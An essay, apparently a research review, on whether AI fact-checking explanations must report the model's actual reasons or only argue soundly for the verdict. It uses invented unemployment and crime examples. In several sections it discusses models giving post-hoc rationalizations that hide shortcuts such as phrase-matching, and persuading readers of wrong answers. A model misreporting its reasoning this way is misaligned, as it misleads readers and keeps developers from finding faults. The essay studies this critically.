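# Must Fact-Checking Explanations Be Faithful to the Model, or Only Sound as Arguments?

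## What a fact-checking explanation is and the two standards for judging it

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true. Journalists do most of it, either inside a newsroom before a story runs or at dedicated organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site that rates politicians' statements. Checking one claim can take a professional several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021).

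Automated fact-checking uses software, now mostly large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece), to do some or all of the work of checking claims. The system takes a claim and gives a verdict, a label such as true, false or not enough evidence. It usually also publishes a few sentences on why the claim got that label, which researchers call the explanation or the justification, mostly interchangeably.

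We can judge a fact-checking explanation by two standards. The first is whether it argues correctly from the evidence to the verdict. The second is whether it reports what actually made the software reach the verdict. An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second, because a system that writes fluent arguments can write a good one for a verdict it reached some other way.

### From claim to justification

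Guo and colleagues divide fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production, and most later writers use a similar division.

In claim detection, the system goes through speeches, articles or social media posts and picks out claims worth checking, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" but not "Water is wet." Some researchers select for checkability instead, and drop a sentence like "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody can collect evidence on it.

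Evidence retrieval is the search for documents, tables or other records relevant to the claim. Research systems often search only Wikipedia, or use whatever a search engine returns, and treat the source as trustworthy. Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because these systems compare the claim with a source without checking whether the source is right.

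Verdict prediction assigns a label to the claim. Some schemes have two labels, many add a third for missing evidence, and PolitiFact's scale has six, the lowest being "pants on fire". Justification production then generates text explaining that label. In *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024) illustrate the process with the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. The retrieved evidence names Brian Helgeland as the director and lists only US citizenship for him. The verdict is "false", and the justification is that Helgeland is American, not English.

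Newer lists of the stages differ slightly. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the plan for a long-running research competition, adds a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 199 papers and found language models used at every stage, but least often in retrieval. A single model can now pick the label and write the explanation in one pass, which makes it harder to see how the two are related.

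Some early systems used no evidence and predicted the verdict from the wording of the claim and details such as who said it. Guo and colleagues warn that this approach misses well-written falsehoods. Supplying evidence does not fully solve the problem. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, describe work on FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims drawn from Wikipedia, in which quirks of the data let a model score well without doing the task properly. A surface pattern that a model uses in place of evidence, such as a claim's wording, is usually called a shortcut.

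### How a system comes by its explanation

The oldest kind of explanation is highlighting, in which the system marks the words in the claim or the evidence that counted most towards the verdict. These words can be found by deleting or masking each word in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes, or by reading the model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots, where a good highlight would pair "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other. Highlights are meant to describe the model, but they can be wrong. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which removing words with high attention weights did not change the prediction.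 Highlights also fall short of an argument, because the reader has to work out why the marked words matter.

Most current systems write prose instead. In the arrangement that Sun calls predict-then-explain, the system first draws a verdict *y* from p(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the claim with its evidence, and then draws an explanation *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*). The explanation depends on the claim, the evidence and the verdict, but not on the reason for the verdict, so whatever writes the explanation (often a separate model) has to supply a reason. If that reason is not the real one, the explanation is a post-hoc rationalization, written to fit a verdict that was reached some other way.

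*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of machine-written justifications, and it treated the task as summarising. The team's model read PolitiFact's own reports, which averaged about 900 words, and picked four sentences as the explanation. They scored these by how much their wording overlapped with the journalists' summary. They also trained one model to choose the sentences and predict the verdict together. Joint training made the verdicts slightly better (0.323 against 0.313, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the chosen sentences matched the journalists' summary slightly less well. The team suspected that the passages a journalist would cite were not quite the ones the model needed to reach a verdict. The differences are small and I would not rely on them, but the mismatch the team suspected is what this debate is about.

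The newest competition tasks go further. In one task of the 2026 CheckThat! lab, the organisers give each system a claim, its verdict and the documents a professional fact-checker consulted, and ask for a full article with citations. The system doesn't decide the verdict, so the article has no decision by the system to report.

In the reverse order, explain-then-predict, the system draws the text first, from p(*z* | *x*), and then the verdict, from p(*y* | *x*, *z*). Step-by-step reasoning by language models, known as chain-of-thought, works this way. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe a version that splits a claim into parts and checks each one. For "The director of Interstellar was born in 1960", the system finds that Interstellar is a film, that Christopher Nolan directed it and that Nolan was born in 1970. The birth year is wrong, so the claim is false.

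Putting the reasoning first allows it to shape the verdict but does not guarantee that it will. Because p(*y* | *x*, *z*) still includes the claim *x*, a model can take its answer straight from the claim without using the reasoning *z*. Sun makes the same point about published reasoning in general, which may be a coherent chain of steps and still rationalise an answer after the fact.

### Faithful, plausible, sound and grounded

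An explanation is *faithful* when it accurately reports what made the model reach its verdict. It is *plausible* when it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both definitions from earlier work and complained that researchers kept confusing the two. As an example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness, they describe a component that learns from human explanations what a good explanation sounds like, then writes explanations of another component's decisions.

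*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness in a way that is easier to apply, by comparing the things an explanation implies were influential with the things that truly were. On this definition an explanation can be partly faithful, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view. They argued that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, which makes strict faithfulness a "unicorn", and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

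An explanation is *sound* as an argument if its premises are true, are correctly sourced, and support the verdict, and if it leaves out no known evidence that would overturn the verdict. Logicians use the word more strictly, for a valid deduction from true premises, but fact-checkers seldom have a deduction to offer. Omissions matter more in their work, because a text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

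*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) formalizes a related idea by treating an explanation as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. The arguments for the verdict must answer every attack on them when the model is confident, but must leave at least one unanswered when it is not. The second condition makes the soundness standard partly a test of faithfulness, because it requires the arguments to reflect the model's uncertainty.

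*Grounded*, the narrowest of the four, means that the evidence given to the system supports the explanation. If that evidence is wrong or one-sided, a grounded explanation will be too.

Researchers have disagreed for some time about which of the two standards an explanation should meet. Guo and colleagues favor faithfulness. They accept that fact-checkers have to persuade, and that evidence alone is a weak justification because it does not show how anyone reached the verdict from it. But they argue in their survey that a good justification "accurately reflects the reasoning of the model" in a readable and plausible form, whether or not the verdict is correct.

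Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "justification" in nearly the opposite sense from Guo and colleagues. Following Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), he takes a justification to give the reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system made it. The two usages differ in the same way as the two standards, so a text that Miller would accept as a justification might not count as one for Guo and colleagues.

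The split between the two standards is older than language models. Early expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, explained their decisions by putting those rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate, and designers moved to arguments for why a decision made sense, which researchers credited with better adoption. The same review warns that heavy reliance on justification can turn into persuasion. Miller also warns that an explainer seeking trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause, even though the person asking wants to understand. A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict also invites overreliance, which means that people accept an AI system's output when it is wrong. Plausibility matters to anyone who wants readers, but nobody in this debate proposes it as a sufficient standard.

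### One claim, three explanations

An invented example shows how an explanation can have one property without another. Someone claims that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years. The official rates for the last five years, from oldest to current, are 3.8, 4.1, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9 percent. The verdict is "false", which is correct because the earliest of these rates, 3.8 percent, is lower than the current 3.9 percent.

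Two models could give this verdict for different reasons. A figure-comparing model could find an earlier rate below the present one. A phrase-matching model could react to the words "lowest in", which appeared mostly in false claims in its training data, and answer "false" whatever the figures were. Either model could produce any of the texts below.

| Text published with the verdict | Sound? | Grounded in the five rates? | Faithful for the figure-comparing model? | Faithful for the phrase-matching model? |
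|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rate was 3.8 percent four years ago" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Claims worded like this are usually false" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "The rate rose last year" | No | No | No | No |

Most editors would print the 3.8 text. It leaves the reader to supply the current rate, but its argument is right whichever model is behind it. In the terms of Matton and colleagues, it implies that past rates influenced the model. But two words of the claim influenced the phrase-matching model, so the implied and actual influences do not overlap.

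The text about wording faithfully describes the phrase-matching model but is a poor argument. Even if its generalisation is true, it gives no information about unemployment, and the same claim would get the same answer in a year of record low unemployment.

"The rate rose last year" is false, because the rate fell from 4.3 to 4.0. A reader who does not look up the figures may well find it plausible, since a rising rate sounds like a reason to doubt the claim. It is not faithful to either model, because neither used it. But if a different model had misread the table and concluded that the rate was rising, the same false sentence would be faithful to that model. Guo and colleagues want a justification to reflect the model's reasoning "regardless of the correctness of the verdict", so an accurate report of a mistake counts as faithful.

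An explanation can also be grounded in the supplied evidence and still be unsound. If retrieval had returned only the last three years, a system might have labelled the claim true and written that the rate had fallen steadily to 3.9 percent, its lowest in the data. The supplied evidence would fully support that explanation, but it would be unsound because the official series also contains the 3.8 percent rate. The reverse is possible too. If the rate had been 3.5 percent thirty years ago, a text citing that figure and the right official table would be sound, but a check against the five supplied rates would mark it as ungrounded.

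### When "faithful" means grounded

Many fact-checking papers use "faithful" to mean grounded. The clearest case is *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which defines faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. One error it describes is crediting a list of jokes to "Fritz Foxworthy", a blend of two people in the source. In a human evaluation of 20 explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote from a plain prompt, only 20 percent were faithful in this sense. The result shows that a model that is now old often invented or misquoted material. It doesn't show whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones, though the title could suggest that it does.

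The term "faithfulness" is also used this way outside fact-checking. *WinSyn* (2026), on question answering for businesses, uses an automatic grader that splits an answer into claims and looks for each in the retrieved passages. A supported claim earns one point and a partly supported claim earns half a point. The "faithfulness" score is the total divided by the number of claims. The grader is instructed that this score measures grounding, not factual correctness.

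Surveys also vary in what they mean by "faithfulness". Vykopal and colleagues write of limited faithfulness to evidence in one place and, in another, of rationales that fail to reflect "the evidence or reasoning", which covers both senses. Eldifrawi and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for consistency between the explanation and the verdict. All three texts in the table are at least offered in support of "false", and a text could agree perfectly with its verdict while being neither grounded in the evidence nor an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

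### What it takes to check each standard

Soundness can be judged from the text and the evidence. A reader with the official statistics can check the 3.8 text in a minute, without knowing what software, if any, produced it. Evaluation schemes already work this way. Under the rubric in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), a grader receives the claim, the extracted evidence, the label and the justification, and needs no access to a model. For a claim labelled true, the justification has to show that no critical context is missing. Omissions are hard to detect because the text doesn't show what was left out, and a grader who sees only the extracted evidence will miss whatever retrieval missed.

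Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model, so the same 3.8 text is faithful in one column of the table and unfaithful in the next. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They describe a system that marks sensible words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would learn to distrust explanations that mark punctuation, even though the markings would never be faithful to the model.

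Checking faithfulness therefore requires testing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates the requirement as a counterfactual test that the explanation could fail. In the unemployment case, a tester could keep the figures and reword the claim to avoid "lowest in", or keep the wording and replace 3.8 with 4.8, and see whether the verdict changes. It is harder to say how well such tests work on real systems, and an outside reader of a published fact-check usually cannot run them.

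A process record, which logs the searches the system ran, the sources it opened and the steps it took before the verdict, is a partial substitute. If the log shows that the system never opened the unemployment table, the 3.8 text is a rationalization. If the system did open the table, the text could still be a rationalization, because the phrase-matching model could have opened it too.

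## The argument that a sound case for the verdict is enough

The argument that a sound case is enough starts from what readers want to know. Someone who reads a fact-check about unemployment usually wants to know whether the claim about unemployment is true, and a good argument from evidence settles that. The sentence about the 3.8 percent rate answers their question whichever model is behind it. If the sources are open, anyone can check the argument without trusting its author. We also ask no more than this of people, since scientists publish proofs without describing how they found them, and most of us are bad at identifying what caused our own judgments.

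The argument rests mainly on readers being able to check the evidence. If a friend tells you that a claim is false and that she looked into it, you are relying on her, so it matters how careful she was and whether she had a grudge against the speaker. If she shows you the right row in the official table, her grudge stops mattering because you can read the row yourself. Similarly, readers have to rely on the system when an explanation only describes it ("our model found this claim inconsistent with reliable sources"), but they can check the figure themselves when the explanation names it and links to it.

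Her honesty still matters in one respect, because you can read the row she shows you but not the other table she found and left in her bag. So the argument needs a strict standard for a sound case, one that covers omissions, and somebody to check that the case meets it.

### How scientists find results and how they defend them

The best-known precedent comes from the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem from how the same thinker presents it to the public, calling these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He wrote that actual thinking is vague and skips steps that a full argument would need. Anyone who wants to assess the result should therefore work on a "rational reconstruction", a tidied chain of reasoning from starting point to conclusion. Reichenbach held that the fact that nobody actually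 thought that way is never a fair objection to such a reconstruction.

The argument rests on an older idea, that a new idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, this view became widely accepted in the 19th century. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, gives the example of relativity, where the arguments and evidence belong to justification and the details of Einstein's life to discovery. She also quotes two questions that separate discovery from justification for any claim *p*: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" On the view under discussion, a fact-checking explanation has to answer only the second question, and a model's shortcut is part of discovery, like the details of Einstein's life. Human fact-checkers also publish accounts that are tidier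 than the work they did.

Reichenbach's own account supports this less than his slogan does. He wrote that the reconstruction "is bound to actual thinking by the postulate of correspondence", and he expected thinkers to recognise it as what they had meant. An argument from past unemployment rates does not correspond to anything in a model that only matched a phrase. Aufrecht adds that Reichenbach's reconstruction is partly descriptive, so it may preserve the scientist's logical errors, which a philosopher can then criticise. A defender of the soundness standard can drop Reichenbach's condition and keep only the distinction between the two questions, which is still real, but cannot then claim his authority for the standard.

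The separation also fails when a fact-check reports a lack of evidence, which is common. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* reprints an example in which the American fact-checking site Snopes rated a Facebook post about Alan Turing "mostly true" and added that there was no evidence that Turing inspired Apple's logo. That statement is only as reliable as the search behind it. Bacon and Newton thought that a proper method of inquiry supports whatever it produces, and for negative findings they were right. A system that writes "we found no record of this" without having looked has given a false premise, so its explanation is unsound. So when a verdict rests on finding nothing, the soundness standard already requires an accurate record of the process, though not an account of how the model weighed what it did find.

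### Reasons and causes in people

Requiring faithful explanations from machines seems less fair if people don't reliably know why they judge as they do, and psychologists have doubted for decades that they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their most famous study, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by asking what would plausibly cause it. A language model does much the same when it writes a post-hoc rationalization.

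Their conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests, because they also held that people report the real cause accurately when it is conspicuous and plausible. A fact-checker probably knows that she compared two unemployment rates, but she may not know that her dislike of a politician made her read the table less generously.

Later work is divided on how well people know their own reasons. In the "choice blindness" experiments by Johansson and his colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, recounts that most participants did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues, however, that sceptics who cite the stocking study have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. There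 is also little evidence for such a famous topic. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that no empirical research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) still found little research that directly tested people's awareness of how they make everyday choices.

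Choosing stockings or faces is also very different from reading a statistical table. These studies show that sincere people sometimes give reasons that played no part in their judgment. They don't show that fact-checkers usually do so, and the argument from human fallibility would need evidence closer to that.

### Judges and the charge of a double standard

Judges make a better comparison, because they publish reasons for decisions that bind other people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome without a precedent for it may search the case law until he or she finds a justification. Lawyers disagree about how bad this is, in a dispute known as the debate over judicial candour. Some take the tolerant view that the losing side can attack the published reasons, and a higher court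 can overturn them, whatever moved the judge. Others take the stricter view that people read judgments to predict the next case, and insincere reasons are a poor guide to it.

The tolerant answer assumes that somebody can properly test the reasons. Zerilli and his colleagues note that this is often untrue even in court. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge saw the witness. Automated fact-checking has a similar problem when two sources conflict and the system prefers one. A reader may read both and still not be able to tell whether the preference was reasonable.

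Zerilli and his colleagues object more broadly that regulators demand a view of a machine's inner workings but accept a few sentences from a human official. Their main example is a 2018 British House of Lords committee, which thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even though this might delay some uses. Zerilli and his colleagues reply that we explain human conduct by beliefs and aims. For example, we can say that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. They think explanations of algorithms should work at a similar level. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a related view from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand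 how other people decide.

This argument only partly supports the soundness view. "She is saving for a house" is a statement about Mary, and if she really stayed in to avoid someone, the explanation is false, however good a reason saving would have been. The explanations that Zerilli and his colleagues recommend for algorithms are also claims about how a decision was made. In one example, an insurer tells a driver which factors, such as the number of trips taken at night, raised or lowered the predicted risk of an accident. Zerilli and his colleagues want a rough but true account of the decision instead of a technical one. The conclusion that a true account is unnecessary requires a further premise, that we should tolerate rationalizations from machines because we tolerate them from people.

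Several philosophers reject that addition. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as machines but argues that their hidden processes differ. Those of humans are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe, while those of AI systems vary with their data and design and change quickly. Hill's main illustration is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but the point also applies to milder cases. An editor can guess at a colleague's hidden motives, such as party loyalty or a wish to meet a deadline, and watch for them, but few editors would think to check whether a model is reacting to the words "lowest in".

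Peters objects on different grounds, arguing that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she ignores experience the next day, so she starts to decide by that reason even if she did not do so the first time. This fits follow-ups to the choice-blindness studies, in which participants who saw the same faces again kept choosing the one they had defended, even though it was not their original choice. In another experiment, on political opinions, people still held attitudes a week after mistakenly defending them, especially if they had given reasons. The kind of explanation program Peters discusses has no such effect on the model it describes.

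This explains well why human rationalizations do less damage than one might expect. It fits present systems less neatly, because Peters had in mind a separate program that explains a finished decision, whereas a model that writes its reasoning before its verdict may be influenced by that reasoning. But the influence usually ends with the claim being checked. Unless someone retrains the model or stores the reason as a rule, nothing ensures that it will treat the next unemployment claim the same way. A publisher could make up for this by comparing each new verdict with the reasons it printed for earlier ones.

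Holding people and machines to the same standard could also mean raising the standard for people instead of lowering it for machines. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) takes this approach, arguing that opaque decisions threaten personal autonomy whether a person or an AI system makes them. Zerilli and his colleagues would accept a stricter rule for machines that had become far more accurate and less biased than people.

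Hill and Peters both address how far to rely on a decision-maker. Neither gives a reason to doubt an argument that a reader has checked from premises to verdict. The comparison with people matters most when the reader has not checked the argument, and in that case it supports the soundness view less than its defenders suppose.

### What a sound case has to contain

Soundness is a demanding standard, even though it doesn't require the system to describe how it reached its verdict. Suppose someone claims that crime in a town has doubled under the present mayor. Police recorded 10,000 offences in the year before the mayor took office and 10,400 last year. Burglaries rose from 200 to 400. During that time the police also began to count online fraud, which added 600 offences to last year's total.

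The premises have to be true and correctly sourced. An explanation with the verdict "true" that cited 20,000 recorded offences would convince most readers but fail this requirement.

The premises also have to support the verdict. "Burglaries rose from 200 to 400" is accurate, comes from the right table and describes a doubling. But it doesn't show how crime as a whole changed, because burglaries are a small part of it. Such mistakes are hard to spot because every fact in the text is correct.

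Next, the explanation must include the relevant evidence. Suppose it says that the claim is false because recorded crime rose by only 4 percent. The figure and the verdict are right, but the explanation leaves out the change in counting. Without online fraud, the total would have fallen 2 percent, to 9,800. The case for "false" still holds despite this omission. If the claim had been that crime rose slightly, the case for the verdict would have failed because of the same omission.

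Finally, the verdict must be no stronger than the evidence. The records justify "false" because they don't show anything close to a doubling, however the offences are counted. They would not justify saying that crime fell, because many offences are never reported to the police.

An explanation can be plausible without any of this. The text with the invented total, the one about burglaries and the one that leaves out fraud could all persuade a reader who knew nothing else about the town.

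The condition about relevant evidence depends on whose knowledge counts. If "known" evidence means whatever the system retrieved, a poor search makes it easier for an explanation to pass, and soundness means no more than groundedness. The condition therefore has to cover what a competent search would have found. That makes it much harder to certify that an explanation meets the condition, and a checker will sometimes get it wrong.

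On this strict reading, no sound case exists for a wrong verdict if the evidence against it can be found. A system that relied on wording and called a true unemployment claim false could still write a fluent defence, but the defence would contain a false premise, a bad inference or a gap. A publisher who printed only verdicts with sound cases would therefore catch many of the errors that shortcuts cause, without finding the shortcuts themselves. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it depends entirely on someone checking that each case is sound.

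### Checking the form of an argument

Kotonya and Toni have gone furthest in turning ideas like these into definitions for fact-checking. Their 2024 framework covers "rationalizing" explanations, which are short, coherent justifications for a prediction. They deliberately set aside how the explanation relates to the model and ask what form a good justification should take. They sort explanations by how structured they are.

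A free-form explanation is a series of statements, like the Snopes text on Turing. It only needs coherence, meaning that none of its statements contradict each other. A deductive explanation also specifies how the statements connect. In one example, daffodils are perennials, perennials have a minimum life span of two years, and so a daffodil can live for more than two years. Kotonya and Toni add tests for deductive explanations, such as non-circularity (no statement may lead back to itself) and relevance (every statement must connect to the verdict). The daffodil example passes both, but its conclusion, though true, is slightly stronger than its premises, which only establish a life span of at least two years.

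An argumentative explanation contains whole arguments, which can support or attack each other. Kotonya and Toni give the example of the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House, for which the verdict is "refuted". One argument is that the country is a republic and so has no king. Another is that the White House is the president's official residence and so cannot be a king's. These two support each other because they reach the same conclusion. A third argument is that the head of state is the president, since republics usually give their head that title, and it supports the argument about the residence.

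The property closest to soundness is what Kotonya and Toni call acceptability, which requires the arguments for a confident verdict to answer every attack. The White House arguments pass because nothing attacks them. But suppose someone objects that the head of state is a king, because a magazine drew him wearing a crown. This contradicts the premise that the country has no king. The argument that the head of state is the president contradicts the objection in turn, so the explanation still passes. Without that argument, the objection would go unanswered and a confident "refuted" would no longer be acceptable. The framework also scores acceptability based on the share of attacks that some other argument answers. A confident verdict should score 1 and an unconfident one should not.

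Unlike most ways of grading explanations, acceptability accounts for counter-arguments. But the framework does not require premises to be true. The explanation could answer the objection just as well by falsely asserting that no magazine ever printed such a drawing.

A related property in the framework, dialectical faithfulness, ties the strength of the arguments to the model's confidence. When the model is fully confident, the explanation should contain no argument that directly contradicts the verdict. An overconfident model could meet that requirement by leaving out contrary evidence, which soundness forbids. Kotonya and Toni also hope that rationalizing explanations will help win users' trust. Passing their tests would show that an explanation is well constructed, but readers would still have to check whether it is right.

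### Explanations as arguments to evaluate

The closest recent statement of the view comes from Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs. They want people to treat these explanations as arguments for a human decision-maker to evaluate, rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning. On this view, the explanations are valuable because they bring out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. In high-stakes work, they would even restrict the model to giving arguments without a decision. In medicine, for example, the model would set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor would choose.

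The same paper also states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and it describes usefulness as a complement to faithfulness, never a substitute. This is in tension with its apparent full endorsement of the soundness standard, and Herrewijnen and colleagues offer no experiments that might settle which position to revise.

Whether a sound argument is enough depends partly on who decides and what they do next. A doctor weighing the evidence for two diagnoses can use a good argument from any source. When the model makes the decision, Herrewijnen and colleagues want its explanation to help developers, regulators and affected people audit and contest the result. A false account of the decision is useless for that purpose or even harmful, since a developer who believed it would repair the wrong part of the system. An automated fact-checker that publishes its own verdicts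 makes the decision too, but its readers are often more like the doctor. Someone who only wants to know whether to repeat a claim about unemployment can safely act on the 3.8 percent figure, whatever produced it.

### A fluent writer can argue for either verdict

One objection is that language models can write a convincing case for almost anything. If a model can defend "true" and "false" equally well, the reader learns nothing from the fact that it defended "false". Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, an effect one group of researchers calls "adversarial helpfulness".

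Defenders of this argument reply that the model can write a plausible case for both verdicts but a sound case for at most one. In the dispute over the town's crime figures, at most one side can have true premises that support its verdict once all the evidence is considered. This is correct, but the argument then depends entirely on whoever has to tell sound cases from merely plausible ones.

Much depends on how often the checker rejects explanations for wrong verdicts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and a checker approves 95 percent of the explanations for the right ones. If the checker also approves 30 percent of the explanations for the wrong ones, 76 right and 6 wrong verdicts are published, and the error rate drops from 20 percent to about 7. If the explanations for wrong verdicts are fluent enough that the checker approves 90 percent of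 them, 18 wrong verdicts are published with the 76 right ones. The error rate is then about 19 percent, so the explanations have barely reduced it.

The checking therefore has to be independent of the writing. The checker should open each cited source, confirm the figure, and ask whether the claim could be true even if every premise is true. The checker also has to search for contrary evidence without relying on the system's search. This takes the most time, but it is the only way to catch an omission. A second model could do some of this if it ran its own search, but a closely related model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the explanation.

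### Readers who do not check

The other objection is that readers seldom open the sources, so an argument they could check doesn't protect them if nobody checks it. This matters less than it seems for a published article, because many readers can benefit when one person checks the sources, and a politician whose claim the article rates false has a strong reason to do so. Scientific papers work in roughly the same way, since few readers repeat the experiments.

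When a chatbot answers one person's question in private, no rival or expert sees the explanation to correct it, so only that reader can check it. The argument that soundness is enough is therefore much stronger for fact-checks that stay public than for answers a system writes on demand.

Another reply is that the system should present evidence instead of recommending an answer. Miller, who had warned that convincing explanations can mislead, later proposed such a system, which he calls evaluative AI. It gives the evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides. The medical example from Herrewijnen and colleagues works the same way, and they also suggest using different models as advocates for different positions. For the unemployment claim, the system would show the 3.8 percent rate on one side and, on the other, the fact that the present rate is the lowest of the last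 four. Since the system gives no verdict, its explanation cannot misreport one, and most of the dispute over faithfulness no longer applies.

Evaluative AI requires more work from readers, and the objection was that readers do little. It therefore suits a professional fact-checker or a doctor better than someone scrolling through a news feed. It also works badly for some claims, since the claim about the King of the United States has no honest second side. A compromise for general readers would be to keep the verdict and print the strongest evidence against it with a reply to that evidence, much as acceptability requires. Either way, the system still selects the evidence, so it can leave something out of a two-sided display as easily as out of a one-sided argument.

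## The argument that an explanation must report what drove the verdict

If the unemployment claim is changed slightly to "unemployment is at its lowest in three years", it becomes true, because the last three rates are 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9 percent. The phrase-matching model still answers "false" because the claim contains the words "lowest in", and it still gives the justification "The rate was 3.8 percent four years ago."

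That sentence was a good explanation when the claim covered 50 years. It is a bad one now, because four years ago falls outside the period in the claim. But the figure is still correct and comes from the official table, so a hurried reader will see a lower number next to the word "false" and move on.

The soundness standard rejects this text too. But the model ignored the figures for both claims. It still got the 50-year claim right, and nobody reading its sound explanation of that verdict could have guessed that it would get the three-year claim wrong. Four arguments for faithful explanations start from this problem, and they don't all lead to the same rule for publishers.

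### What readers take "because" to mean

A label followed by "because" can be read as a statement about the claim or about how the system rated it. "Unemployment is not at a 50-year low, because the rate was 3.8 percent four years ago" is about unemployment. "We rated this claim false because the rate was 3.8 percent four years ago" is about the rating, and it is untrue if the phrase-matching model produced that rating. Readers who read the label and its explanation the second way come away with a false belief about the system, even if every figure is right.

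Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two conclusions a reader might draw from a passage that a program has highlighted. The reader might think that the program first picked the passage as a summary and then based its decision on it, or that the program decided first and then picked the passage as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg worked out these interpretations by argument and did not survey readers, so the paper does not show how many people draw either conclusion.

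Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A program wrongly rates it as negative because of the word "Iran". With "Hawaii" in its place, the rating would be positive. But one part of the program has learned to highlight the words that people would highlight, so it passes on "disappointed", and a second part rates the review from that word alone. The user sees an understandable mistake about "disappointed" and learns nothing about the program's prejudice against Iran. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is worse than a plain error, much as a lie is worse than an innocent mistake.

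Their remedy does not require the program to disclose everything that influenced it. The program decides from the full text, picks a passage, and checks that the passage alone leads it to the same decision. The passage is then accurately presented to the user as evidence for a decision already made. So this argument rules out misdescribing the explanation, and a publisher could satisfy it with a label: "Our system rated this claim false. We collected the evidence below afterwards."

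The check on the passage is weaker in fact-checking than in film reviews because a fact-checking model needs the claim as input. The phrase-matching model will label any claim containing "lowest in" false, whatever evidence comes with it. The 3.8 percent figure would therefore pass the check, but so would irrelevant evidence, such as a table of rainfall.

### Shortcuts and bias behind good arguments

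Guo and colleagues think that justifying verdicts is even more important for software than for journalists, because developers may use models whose workings nobody understands. Sun points out that a convincing but unfaithful explanation can hide faults in such a model, including its misuse of evidence. Two recent experiments illustrate such faults.

Many automated fact-checkers receive a reliability label with each source, such as "high" or "low", often from a service that rates news sites. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped the high and low labels without changing the source names or the text of the evidence. They think a label should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search further, but the verdict should depend on the content of the evidence. Confidence and searching responded as they wanted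 in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4 to 23 percent of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 16 to 50 percent of those from Veri-R1, a small model built for checking claims.

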